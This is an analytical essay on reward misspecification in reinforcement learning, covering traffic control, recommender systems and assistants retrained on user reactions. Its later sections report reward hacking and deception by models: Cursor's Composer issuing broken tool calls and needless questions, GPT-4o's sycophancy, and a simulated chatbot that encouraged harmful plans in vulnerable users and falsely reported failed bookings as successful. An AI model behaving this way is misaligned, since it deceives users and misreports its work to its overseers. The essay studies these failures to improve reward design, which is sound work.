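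Simulated traffic is sensitive to the researchers' assumptions even before a policy is trained. *Highway Congestion Reduction through Reinforcement Learning Based Eulerian Headway Control* (2024) models two kilometres of Interstate 24 with a merge. Simulated drivers who changed lanes too aggressively caused permanent congestion, while those who were too timid hardly used the other lanes. The researchers tuned the drivers until the traffic looked plausible. Another equally plausible setting could change how much a policy gains by blocking a ramp, and therefore how large the policy's network must be before it learns to block one.

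The Nashville team reduced this problem by replaying speeds recorded on the highway for the first car in each simulation. But the replayed car can't react to anything behind it. The simulator also has only one lane, whereas drivers on a real highway could overtake a slow automated car, so the 27.5% loss of speed in free-flowing traffic is probably an overestimate. The fuel savings may also be overestimates, because other drivers can fill the larger gaps and because the researchers expected automated cars to make up only 1–3% of real traffic, compared with 4% in the simulations in the table. The team tested the effect of drivers filling the gaps with a model of lane changes.

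Training across many simulated conditions can make a policy more reliable on the road. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) varies the mass, drag, engine and tyre grip of a car that learns to damp traffic waves. This prepares the policy for different vehicles, but it can't reveal a drawback that the reward leaves out. A policy that saves fuel by driving slowly might learn to do so in every kind of car.

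The sudden drops are the hardest result to apply to live systems. Pan and colleagues' trusted policy for the stopped-car task had a hidden layer of only four units, far smaller than any commercial recommender, so the sizes at which their policies changed can't be used to predict where a commercial one would. None of the published tests of the deployments at YouTube, DiDi and Lyft varied the strength of the learner while tracking something its reward omitted, so they don't settle the question either. An operator could run that test before a launch by training policies of several sizes on the same reward and comparing them on a separate measure, such as the longest wait on any ramp. The test would need to include the size the operator planned to deploy, because good results from smaller policies would not rule out a sudden drop.

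## Surveys, return visits and constraints in recommender rewards, 2021–2026

An operator can add a missing outcome to the reward if it can measure that outcome. From about 2021, engineers at several platforms tried this with recommenders that had learned from clicks and watch time. Some added survey answers or return visits to the reward, and others limited how much the main goal could improve at the expense of secondary ones. Most of the results come from the companies' own A/B tests.

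### Predicting survey answers that nobody gave

Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues at Google (2021) changed the reward of a REINFORCE recommender, the type YouTube had used since the late 2010s. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* describes a large commercial platform without naming it. The platform picks something a user recently watched or read and asks for a rating from one to five. The response rate is about 2%, and there are thousands of recorded engagements for every answer.

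Survey answers contain information that the logs lack. In more than two million rated interactions, people who had finished the same share of an item often rated it very differently.

If the reward used only the ratings people gave, it would hardly differ from the old one. The researchers therefore added a second network, which predicts whether the user would have given each item a rating of four or five. Filling in missing data like this is called *imputation*. The second network uses the recommender's own summaries of the user and the item. Until it has learned to predict well, the recommender trains on engagement alone. After that, the reward is

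engagement × predicted chance of satisfaction

In live tests, this reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfying engagement. Setting the reward to zero whenever the predicted chance was below 75% gave better results.

| Item | Minutes watched | Predicted chance of satisfaction | Minutes × chance | With the 75% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thriller | 20 | 65% | 13 | 0 |
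| Documentary | 12 | 90% | 10.8 | 10.8 |

With multiplication alone, the thriller's extra minutes outweigh its lower rating. The cut-off reverses the order.

The team ran an A/B test for over a month against the same recommender with an engagement-only reward.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Ratings of five | +0.48% |
| Ratings of one or two | −1.89% |
| Satisfying engagement, as estimated by a model | +0.23% |
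| Unsatisfying engagement, as estimated by a model | −0.93% |
| Likes | +0.53% |
| Dislikes | −1.11% |
| Items dismissed | −3.03% |

The changes in likes, dislikes and dismissals are good evidence because the satisfaction network was not trained on those signals. The recommender only nominated candidates for a separate ranking model, which may have weakened the effect. Christakopoulou and colleagues do not report total engagement, so it is unclear whether these gains came with less viewing.

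### How a satisfaction predictor can go wrong

Most of the ratings were high, and the researchers suspect that people tend to answer when they have enjoyed something. A later version of the paper, *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, cites a 2020 study by some of the same researchers on this response bias.

Suppose that 600 of 1,000 viewings satisfy the viewer, and that 3% of satisfied viewers answer the survey but only 1% of dissatisfied ones do. The platform receives 18 good ratings and 4 bad ones, so 82% of the ratings are good although only 60% of the viewings satisfied the viewer. At these response rates, an item that satisfies half its viewers would get 75% good ratings and reach the cut-off.

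The researchers gave bad ratings three or five times the normal weight in training, so that the network would not predict satisfaction in every case. They then rescaled its predictions to match the actual mix of answers. This helps the network learn from a lopsided sample, but it does not correct for the people who never answered.

The recommender can also exploit the network's mistakes. If the network predicted 76% for the thriller instead of 65%, the thriller's reward would rise from 0 to 15.2 and exceed the documentary's. Training would favour the thriller because of the error. New ratings could eventually correct the prediction, but at a 2% response rate this might take a long time for an item that few people watch.

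The team had some protection against this, because the model that estimated satisfying engagement in the live test differed in design and inputs from the one used in the reward. That makes the two models less likely to make the same mistakes, but if both learned from the same surveys, they share the response bias. The team also used live results to choose between designs. Predicting whether a rating would be good worked better than predicting the rating itself, and Christakopoulou and colleagues suggest this may be because the first approach was closer to how the measuring model was trained. Some of the estimated gain could therefore come from agreement between the two models.

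The cut-off may work poorly for people who rate harshly. The network predicted ratings about as well from information about the user alone as from information about the item alone, perhaps because some people are harsh raters. If it predicted less than 75% for nearly everything such a person watched, almost all their rewards would be zero and the recommender would learn little about what they like.

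### When Twitter should hold back a notification

A rating covers one item, but a recommender's effects can build up over many. Each notification may be harmless, for example, but people who get a lot of them learn to ignore the app. A system that optimizes only for the next response will send every notification, because people can only open the ones it sends.

Twitter had dealt with this by setting a daily limit and sending only notifications that users were likely enough to open. O'Brien, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Should I send this notification?*, replaced the fixed threshold with a policy that maximises the discounted number of notifications opened in future. They write that this is still not the true objective, because users may open a notification without getting any value from it.

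They first modelled how users respond based on *streaks*, the number of notifications in a row that a user has opened or ignored. People on a streak of ignored notifications were less likely to open the next one. The ignored notifications may not have caused this decline, since someone who opens notifications only at weekends would show the same pattern. Twitter had sent notifications by fixed rules and kept no record of those it held back, so they could not tell from the logs which explanation was right.

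The researchers therefore guessed the share of the effect that was causal, κ, and tried several values. The predicted chance of opening is

p × [1 + κ(f − 1)]

where p is the ordinary prediction for that notification and f is the change in open rate associated with the streak. Suppose people who have ignored three notifications open the next at half their usual rate, so f = 0.5, and p is 10%. At κ = 1, the chance falls to 5%. At κ = 0.2 it falls only to 9%, and at κ = 0 notifications have no effect on later behaviour, so the best policy is to send them all.

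The system compares the long-run value of sending and waiting. A sent message may be opened, which improves the streak, or ignored, which worsens it. Waiting leaves the streak unchanged. The result is a table of the minimum p for each streak and each of six user types.

Twitter tested the policy for 33 days. The table shows changes from the old threshold system. The changes in total opens are calculated from notifications sent and open rate.

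| Policy | Change in daily limit | Notifications sent | Open rate | Total opens | Daily users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send everything | None | +16.78% | −11.97% | +2.8% | +0.41% |
| Send everything | +2 | +24.95% | −15.52% | +5.6% | +0.50% |
| Learned, κ = 0.2 | +2 | −5.79% | +7.96% | +1.7% | +0.20% |
| Learned, κ = 0.4 | None | −13.08% | +14.48% | −0.5% | −0.34% |
| Learned, κ = 0.6 | +1 | −12.65% | +14.72% | +0.2% | −0.22% |

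O'Brien and colleagues judge the policy with κ = 0.2 the best because it sent fewer notifications than the old system and still gained daily users. But sending every notification produced the most opens, which the learned policy was supposed to maximise over time. The damage from too many notifications may take longer than 33 days to appear, or the user model may overstate it. The number of people who kept notifications switched on did not differ significantly between the policies. The policies also had different daily limits, so the test can't isolate the effect of κ.

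In a conference poster, *Is now a good time?*, the same team (O'Brien, Wu and colleagues) describes another version, tuned to focus on the types of user for whom the model worked well. They report that it raised daily users by 2.3%, but it also sent 17.95% more notifications than the old system, and the open rate fell by 13.22%. Anyone who opens a notification counts as a daily user, so a system can raise that number by sending more notifications. Whether the tuned version improved on the old system depends on which measure is used to judge it.

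### Return time as a reward at Kuaishou

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, rewarded its recommender for bringing people back sooner. In *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023) trained a policy to minimise the time between the end of one session and the start of the next. Other models predict eight responses to each video, including long views, likes and comments, and the policy sets the weight of each prediction for a given user at a given moment. The app then shows the six videos with the highest weighted scores.

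Return time is a difficult reward to learn from because news, public events and weekends affect it, and heavy users come back quickly whatever they see. The team divided each return time by a rough prediction of it, so a user who was expected after ten hours but came back after eight would score 0.8. They also trained separate policies for more and less active users.

The reward arrives hours or days after the recommendations that may have influenced it. To give the policy something to learn from in the meantime, the team added an immediate reward equal to the seconds watched plus the number of likes, follows, comments and shares, so a like counts as much as one extra second of viewing. The policy also received a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations.

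Kuaishou compared the policy with an automated search for good weights in a test on randomly assigned users. After about 100 days, users with the policy opened the app 0.45% more often, the number of daily users was 0.2% higher, and the share of users who returned the next day was 0.053% higher. These changes are small, but Cai and colleagues treat a 0.01% rise in retention as statistically significant on a platform of this size.

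People can return often and still be badly served. Suppose one person watches for an hour every evening and another watches for ten minutes six times a day. Their daily totals are the same, but the first is away for 23 hours at a time and the second for less than four on average. A reward for short gaps favours moving people from the first pattern to the second, even if they would rather check their phones less. People also return out of habit or because their friends are there, as in the invented video app where the cliffhanger policy won at every discount factor.

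The system records a return time only when a user comes back, so it has none for users who leave for good. Cai and colleagues do not explain how training handles those users, although losing them is the worst outcome for retention.

Pinterest has tried to connect return visits to the items users save. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes ranking items by the chance that a user will save them and later come back to them, which does not require reinforcement learning. Returning to a saved recipe is probably better evidence of value than opening the app, though people also save things they only hope to use.

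### Why fast signals are tempting

Kuaishou's combination of return time and immediate engagement reflects a trade-off that most of these systems face. In a 2024 talk at QCon, a software conference, Saurabh Gupta and Gaurav Chakravorty described choosing a horizon as a trade-off between causality and correlation with the long-term metric. A click follows directly from a recommendation but is a poor guide to whether someone will still use the app next year. A visit next month is closer to what the company cares about, but many other things will have influenced it.

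Suppose 60% of users return the next day, and a better policy would raise this to 60.05%. With a single day's data, a company would need about 15 million users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. Most companies don't have that many users, and a learner has to find many such differences.

ShareChat, an Indian social media company, ran into this problem when it tried to learn the weights in its ranking formula. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues, 2024) describes a short-video recommender that combines predictions of nine kinds of behaviour, such as likes and shares. Engineers had previously looked for the weights that correlated best with retention, then adjusted them by hand through repeated A/B tests.

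The new method treats a set of weights as an action and searches for the set that most improves a single top-level metric, such as retention. This is closer to a bandit than to full reinforcement learning because it involves making one choice and measuring the result. The team gave 4.5 million users randomly varied weights for three weeks, then reweighted the data to estimate how other weights would have performed.

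With the number of retained users as the reward, the estimate was so uncertain that it allowed for an increase of up to 300%, which no change to a recommender could plausibly produce. The estimated gain became statistically significant when the reward was replaced with a learned metric, a combination of signals trained on past A/B tests to detect improvements in the top-level metric more reliably. In a two-week live test with 6.4 million users, the new weights improved the learned metric. In a test on another platform, they also significantly increased retention and time spent.

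The learned metric is a proxy for retention, which is also a proxy. It agreed with the top-level metric in past tests, but weights unlike any the company has tried could raise one metric without raising the other. Measuring retention separately in the live tests was therefore an important check, although the first test defined retention only as using the app the next day.

Jeunen and colleagues also found that a learner can exploit the estimate before being deployed to any users. One common estimate divides the reweighted rewards by the total of the reweighting factors. If engineers draw the weights uniformly at random from a fixed range, little data supports candidate weights near or beyond the edge of that range. The total shrinks there, so the estimated reward can rise even though users would be no better off. The team recommends drawing the weights from a bell curve, which has no hard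 edge. They also maximised a cautious lower bound on the reward instead of the estimate, so that a candidate supported by little data would not win by luck.

### YouTube's Learned Ranking Function

YouTube replaced its hand-designed ranking formula with a learned one. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2024) describes a small neural network that uses predictions of users' behaviour to order the videos on a page. YouTube launched it on the page where people watch videos, then on the home page and in Shorts, its short-video feed. The main reward measures users' satisfaction with what they watch, and the paper refers to earlier work for this measure.

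Earlier methods for ranking whole pages usually assumed that a user who leaves a page without clicking is worth nothing afterwards. But someone who ignores the suggestions beside a video may well open YouTube's home page an hour later. The new system therefore estimates each video's *lift*, the future reward if the user clicks it minus the future reward if they leave. It ranks videos by

chance of a click ÷ (chance of a click + chance of leaving) × lift

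In an invented example, a user who leaves the page will earn the system 20 points later.

| Video | Chance of a click ÷ (click + leaving) | Future reward after a click | Score if leaving is worth 0 | Score with lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar clip | 0.8 | 22 | 17.6 | 1.6 |
| Long interview | 0.5 | 30 | 15 | 5 |

The clip gets more clicks, but most of the reward that follows would have come anyway. YouTube tested this by setting the value of leaving to zero. The satisfaction metric for the watch page rose by 0.2%, so a team responsible only for that page would have called the change an improvement, but the metric for the whole platform fell by 0.46%.

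The first version of the system raised the main metric by 0.21% over the old formula (95% confidence interval 0.04–0.38%). A better model of when people click or leave added 0.66%. Wu and colleagues do not report survey answers, so the value of these gains depends on how good the metric is.

YouTube also has secondary goals, which the paper does not name. Formally, the system aims to maximise the main reward while keeping each secondary reward above a minimum. In practice, it adds weighted secondary rewards to the main one, and fixed weights caused problems whenever engineers changed the model. Suppose one video has a main lift of 10 and a secondary lift of 1, and another has 8 and 4. With a weight of 1 on the secondary goal, the second video wins 12 to 11. If a new model predicts secondary lifts on half the scale, the first video wins 10.5 to 10, even though nobody chose to give the secondary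 goal less priority.

The system now resets the weights during training. It occasionally moves a random video to the top of the page and records what follows. It then checks how well the combined score correlates with the secondary rewards from those videos. It chooses weights that keep each correlation above a set level while changing the main objective as little as possible. In the example, it would double the weight to 2 and restore the old ranking. Wu and colleagues report that one change to the model's design moved a secondary metric by 13.15% under fixed weights and by 1.46% with the new method.

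This constraint is looser than those on cooling plants, where the controller rejects any action it predicts will break a limit. YouTube's version keeps an average relationship steady, so an individual recommendation can still do badly on a secondary goal. Engineers also still have to decide how much the goals matter when they choose the minimum levels, which they do with the help of live tests.

### Twitter's ranking and what users said they wanted

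In February 2023, outside researchers audited Twitter and compared its engagement-based ranking with users' stated preferences (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). The ranking relied on predictions of engagement such as replies and retweets, and the audit does not identify it as reinforcement learning.

The researchers recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each of them, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants rated both sets in random order, without being told which was which. They judged each tweet's emotions and politics, and said whether they wanted to see more like it. The table gives the differences between the two sets in standard deviations.

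| Measure | Twitter's ranking compared with most recent tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

Both sets of tweets depended on whom people followed, so that choice alone can't explain the differences. Twitter's own tests had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site, yet they liked its political selections less than those in a plain list of recent tweets. They slightly preferred the ranking for tweets in general, so engagement was still a somewhat useful guide to what they wanted.

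Milli and colleagues had expected the audit to show that the ranking made readers happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankings for retention and people should return to things that make them feel good. Readers did report more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety, so testing for retention evidently did not remove the unpleasant material.

The sample was younger and more Democratic than the Twitter users in a national survey. The study also covers only one moment and does not establish that the ranking has a lasting effect on people's opinions. In a separate experiment around the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues changed the ranking on Facebook and Instagram and found no significant effect on hostility between parties over periods of up to three months. That experiment could not measure how rankings change what people choose to post, which was the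 complaint about Facebook's 2018 formula.

### The trouble with stated preferences

Milli and colleagues also built a third timeline for each person, made up of the ten tweets that the person most wanted to see from the same set of about twenty. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's ranking, but nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. The timeline contained less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other side. It did not significantly change how readers felt about either side.

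People may therefore get a calmer feed by asking for one in which nobody criticises them. That is a failure if the designer hoped to reduce political hostility, but not if the reader wanted to relax.

The result may partly reflect the small pool of tweets, about half of which Twitter had already picked for engagement. Some readers might have welcomed polite tweets from the other side if there had been any. Agan and colleagues found the opposite on Facebook, where ranking by stated preferences reduced the share of posts from people's own racial or religious group. Politics may be different because people prefer their own side even after thinking about it.

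Stated preferences also have more ordinary faults. Participants get tired when they answer questions about twenty tweets, and Milli and colleagues could not rule out an effect even after excluding people who failed attention checks. Some people may say they want what they think they should want. Someone can also sincerely ask for documentaries on Sunday and just as sincerely prefer a comedy after work on Monday, so a difference between what people say and what they do does not show which to trust.

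Several researchers have proposed using what users say and what they do to correct each other. Milli and colleagues describe an earlier method that counts engagement only as far as it predicts what users say they value, and another, by Agarwal and colleagues, that uses return visits to judge whether recommendations fit people's considered preferences. Milli and colleagues also tried changing their own timeline so that, when a reader liked two tweets equally, it showed the one without hostility towards the other side. This greatly reduced such hostility without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side. The change doesn't give readers tweets they say they like less, but the researchers, not the readers, decided that hostility should break the tie.

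## Assistants retrained on users' reactions, 2025–2026

Some companies train chatbots and coding assistants with a reward based on users' reactions, such as pressing a thumbs-up button or undoing an edit. Like watch time on a video site, these reactions are only a proxy. Cursor, OpenAI and Meta have each published an account of what went wrong when they trained an assistant this way.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

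Cursor first trained on users' live reactions with Tab, a feature that suggests a programmer's next edit. Cursor says that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and the company can see which suggestions people accept. It reports that after retraining, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If so, people accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had to ignore fewer.

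Composer carries out whole tasks. Each round of its retraining uses billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from people's work with the current version. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor runs each new version on a set of test tasks and releases it only if there are no significant regressions. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

Retraining quickly keeps the training data close to what the current model does. With older data, training would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

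### Why broken calls and needless questions paid

Broken tool calls worked to Composer's advantage because Cursor at first discarded them. For illustration, a successful attempt at a task might earn 1 point and a failed one might lose 1, though Jackson and colleagues don't publish the real values.

| Task | Chance of success | Average reward for a valid attempt | Broken call, discarded | Broken call, counted as a failure |
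|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | +0.8 | 0 | −1 |
| Hard | 20% | −0.6 | 0 | −1 |

In a simple policy-gradient method such as REINFORCE, discarding an example has the same effect as giving it a reward of zero. Training on the hard task makes valid attempts less likely, because they usually lose points. The probabilities of Composer's options must add up to 100%, so broken calls become more likely even though training never rewards one. This process doesn't require the model to plan anything, although Jackson and colleagues describe the broken calls as deliberate. Once Cursor counted broken calls as negative examples, they became the worst choice on both tasks.

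In the other exploit, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write.

If a kept edit earned 1 point, a rejected edit lost 1 and a question earned 0, Composer would score higher by asking whenever an edit had less than a 50% chance of being kept. Above 50%, it would score higher by editing, so it would still make the edits that users were likely to keep. At Cursor, a quirk in the reward meant that the incentive to ask instead of edit never reversed. Jackson and colleagues don't explain the quirk, but a reward equal to the share of edits that users keep would have this effect. Here is how that reward would score three requests on which an edit has a 90%, 60% and 30% chance of being kept.

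| Requests that Composer edits | Average share of edits kept | Expected number of edits kept |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 60% | 1.8 |
| The two easiest | 75% | 1.5 |
| Only the easiest | 90% | 0.9 |

Each time Composer replaces its riskiest edit with a question, the reward rises and the user gets less done.

Cursor noticed the problem by monitoring how often Composer made edits, then changed the reward function to stabilise that rate. Jackson and colleagues give no details of the change. A flat penalty on questions would probably have been a poor fix, since Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous.

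Cursor also used live training to improve Composer 1.5, and reports these A/B results:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Delay before a response | −10.3% |

If the top row is a share of the edits Composer made, Composer could improve it by asking needless questions, as in the invented example. The fall in dissatisfied follow-ups is somewhat reassuring, because a programmer who wanted an edit and got a question might well complain. But the company's account, which outsiders can't check, doesn't include the test's editing rate, sample size or margins of error.

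### OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the problem was clear, and staff changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

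OpenAI trains its models with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like a reply. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changes that look harmless separately can together do this. In an invented example, a user asks about a bad business plan. A candid reply scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9.

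| Weight on approval | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.6 | 6.3 |
| 20% | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| 30% | 6.8 | 6.9 |

Suppose two changes each add 10 percentage points to an initial weight of 10%. The candid reply still ranks first after either change alone, but the flattering reply ranks first after both. OpenAI had tested its changes one at a time before combining them, and each had looked beneficial.

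OpenAI's offline tests of the combined model generally looked good, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update in the A/B test seemed to like it. The company's A/B tests measure thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a model that had learned to please people would be expected to do well. The A/B test was a weak check on the training signal because it relied on the same kind of signal.

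Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and several testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the good test results and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the A/B results look good and the evidence is only qualitative. It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and said it might let volunteers try some updates early. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had said that it focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

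OpenAI's account of the thumbs-up signal's role in the flattery is still only an early assessment. The company has not reported retraining the update without the signal, a test that would show how much of the flattery the signal caused.

### Simulated users who reward harmful replies

Researchers had already shown in simulation that training on approval can produce worse behaviour than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In each round, these users rated their conversations with the model, and the researchers trained it on the best- and worst-rated ones.

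The model had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all the test settings. Within a few rounds of retraining, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement. As a booking assistant, it learned to say that failed bookings had succeeded, because the simulated users couldn't see the error and gave low ratings when told of a failure. The model needed to plan only one or two replies ahead, whereas the simulated recommender that polarised its users planned over a session of 30 articles.

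In those experiments, harmful replies could win over every user. Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of users in the therapy-like setting vulnerable to such replies. The model learned to recognise these users from their background and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Suppose that 2% of users are vulnerable. Honest advice pleases 80% of ordinary users and 30% of vulnerable ones, while encouragement pleases 10% of ordinary users and 90% of vulnerable ones. Average approval is 79% if everyone gets honest advice and about 12% if everyone gets encouragement. If only the vulnerable users get encouragement and the rest get honest advice, it rises to 80.2%. A company that looked only at the average would see a small improvement.

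Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also failed to detect the problem. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original. Adding ordinary safety data improved the test scores but did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy-like setting, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Williams and colleagues then tried using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training. With this filtering, the booking assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but learned to talk people out of booking instead.

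All the users were simulated, and the researchers chose how they would respond. They argue that such feedback is plausible for at least a small minority of people, which is enough for the 2% result to matter. But a real minority might be harder to recognise and might give less consistent ratings.

### Later tests on Meta's users

Meta has since trained chatbots on reactions from real people. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the "Love" reaction, a heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. They chose it partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week.

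Meta trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not trained to earn hearts, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in how often live users gave hearts. Meta then trained three new versions with rewards for predicted hearts, helpfulness and safety, giving predicted hearts a different weight in each version.

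| Weight on hearts | Hearts in a live A/B test | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often gave a heart as a friendly way to end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight began to say goodbye repeatedly, especially when a user's message was unclear. The correlation of 0.95 did not predict this because it was measured on versions whose training did not reward saying goodbye.

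About one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so a 28% rise means about 280 more hearts per million replies. The training changed many more replies than that, making the chatbot's tone more cheerful and roughly halving the number of follow-up questions. Cursor's reward led to more questions, so whether an assistant asks too many or too few seems to depend on how questions affect its reward.

Han and colleagues limited the problem by choosing a lower weight. They also suggest, but did not test, rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply's helpfulness score is high, which would work more like a constraint than a weighted sum.

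*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a different Meta product that lets people create and chat with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Its stated goal was engagement, and the main training reward came from a model of paid annotators' preferences.

The twelfth of 15 versions overfitted to a reward model. One reward model, trained on conversations with the public, scored the new version's replies higher than the old version's 70.7% of the time. Another, trained on internal conversations, did so only 43.7% of the time. In a week-long A/B test, how regularly people used the product hardly changed (+0.05%), and engagement among those who used it fell by 2.9%.

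Meta now treats a large gap between the two reward models as a warning and tries to keep the preference rate below 65%. It applied this rule to the next three versions, and engagement improved again. But staff also changed the training data and the annotators' guidelines to reduce emoji use, so the rule may not fully explain the improvement.

Nie and colleagues also tried models that predict thumbs-up reactions and judged them unsuitable as a direct reward. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common, but not after an early clarifying question. The rate of positive reactions also varied between activities such as romantic role-play and making images, so a model could predict reactions well by recognising the activity without judging the reply. Meta used the predictions only to help select examples for an earlier stage of training.

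At least one bad habit came from the training conversations rather than the reward. In one experiment, the team hid all emojis from the reward model, but the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages, so the team also had to clean up the training conversations.

Neither Meta report confirms the targeted manipulation that Williams and colleagues found, but they don't rule it out, because neither gives separate results for vulnerable users. The largest increases in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, the uses one would want to check first for such manipulation.

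### Whether real users make exploits harder to get away with

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, since it can take advantage of any flaw in how Cursor collects data or calculates rewards. But they argue that exploits are harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to do and will object, which alerts Cursor to the problem much as a bug report would.

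*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a video recommender, similarly claims that user feedback reduces reward hacking because it directly reflects real preferences. In A/B tests, training on user feedback raised watch time by 0.610%, compared with 0.537% for training with a reward model. Both figures measure engagement, so they provide little evidence about reward hacking.

The argument is most convincing for code, because a programmer whose program stops working has good reason to notice and complain, and most of Composer's users respond within an hour of an edit. But Cursor found the needless questions through its own monitoring, and Jackson and colleagues don't say that users reported either exploit.

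Monitoring can catch exploits in simulated training too. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor's researchers noticed the model leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, or using only the terminal, and added rewards to discourage these behaviors. Cursor later reported unexpected reward hacking in Composer 2.5, which it trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2.

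Users also can't report a fault they haven't found. An edit with a security hole may stay in the code for months and count as a success. DiDi's learned reward similarly counted a completed trip as a success, however long the passenger had waited.

People who rate an assistant's responses may enjoy flattery that harms them. The GPT-4o update did well with users in its A/B test, which is strong evidence against relying on ratings to expose this kind of exploit. OpenAI withdrew the update within days of its full release, after monitoring that included user feedback, and thanked the people who had spoken up. Users may therefore have helped to expose the problem, but only after the update had reached a service with 500 million weekly users.

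People who dislike flattery may also stop supplying ratings. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines comments from ChatGPT users, some of whom noticed sycophancy, stopped conversing with the chatbot and used it only for practical tasks. Another user wrote that people begin to accept sycophancy out of loneliness. If 60 of 100 users like a flattering chatbot and half of the other 40 stop chatting with it, approval among those who remain rises from 60% to 75%, although nobody has changed their mind and the chatbot is no better.

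## Reviewing, documenting and regulating rewards, 2021–2026

Cursor and OpenAI discovered the faults in their assistants' rewards after people had started using the retrained models. Designers can find some faults earlier and with less effort by working out how a reward would score behaviour that everyone agrees is bad.

### Eight checks on a written reward

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed reward design in 19 published papers on self-driving cars. They studied ten of the papers closely, usually after writing to the researchers for missing details. They also developed eight checks on reward design, most of which need no training run.

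| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Reward shaping | The reward gives hints about how to drive, such as staying in the middle of the lane, instead of only measuring results |
| Preference order | A plainly worse trip scores higher than a better one |
| Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more risk than people would |
| Loopholes | The trained policy keeps doing something undesirable that earns reward |
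| Missing attributes | A result that matters has no effect on the score |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same result |
| Trial and error | Designers tuned the reward until the policy drove well |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the problem, such as the discount factor or what ends a trip |

Failing any of the first four means that the reward has a fault. The other four are warnings.

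A hypothetical reward illustrates the second and third checks. It gives a car 10 points for each kilometre of progress on a 10-kilometre trip and subtracts a penalty for a crash. The car can drive in a storm or stay parked and put off the trip.

| Outcome | Score if a crash costs 20 | Score if a crash costs 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay parked | 0 | 0 |
| Crash halfway | 30 | −10 |
| Arrive safely | 100 | 100 |

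With a penalty of 20, a crash scores higher than a delay. A penalty of 60 puts the three outcomes in the right order but is still far too low to deter risky driving. If ten trips end in a crash halfway and one arrives safely, the total score is zero, the same as staying parked, even though the car has crashed ten times in 60 kilometres, or once every 6 kilometres. The penalty would have to be a million points to make driving worthwhile only with at least 100,000 kilometres between crashes.

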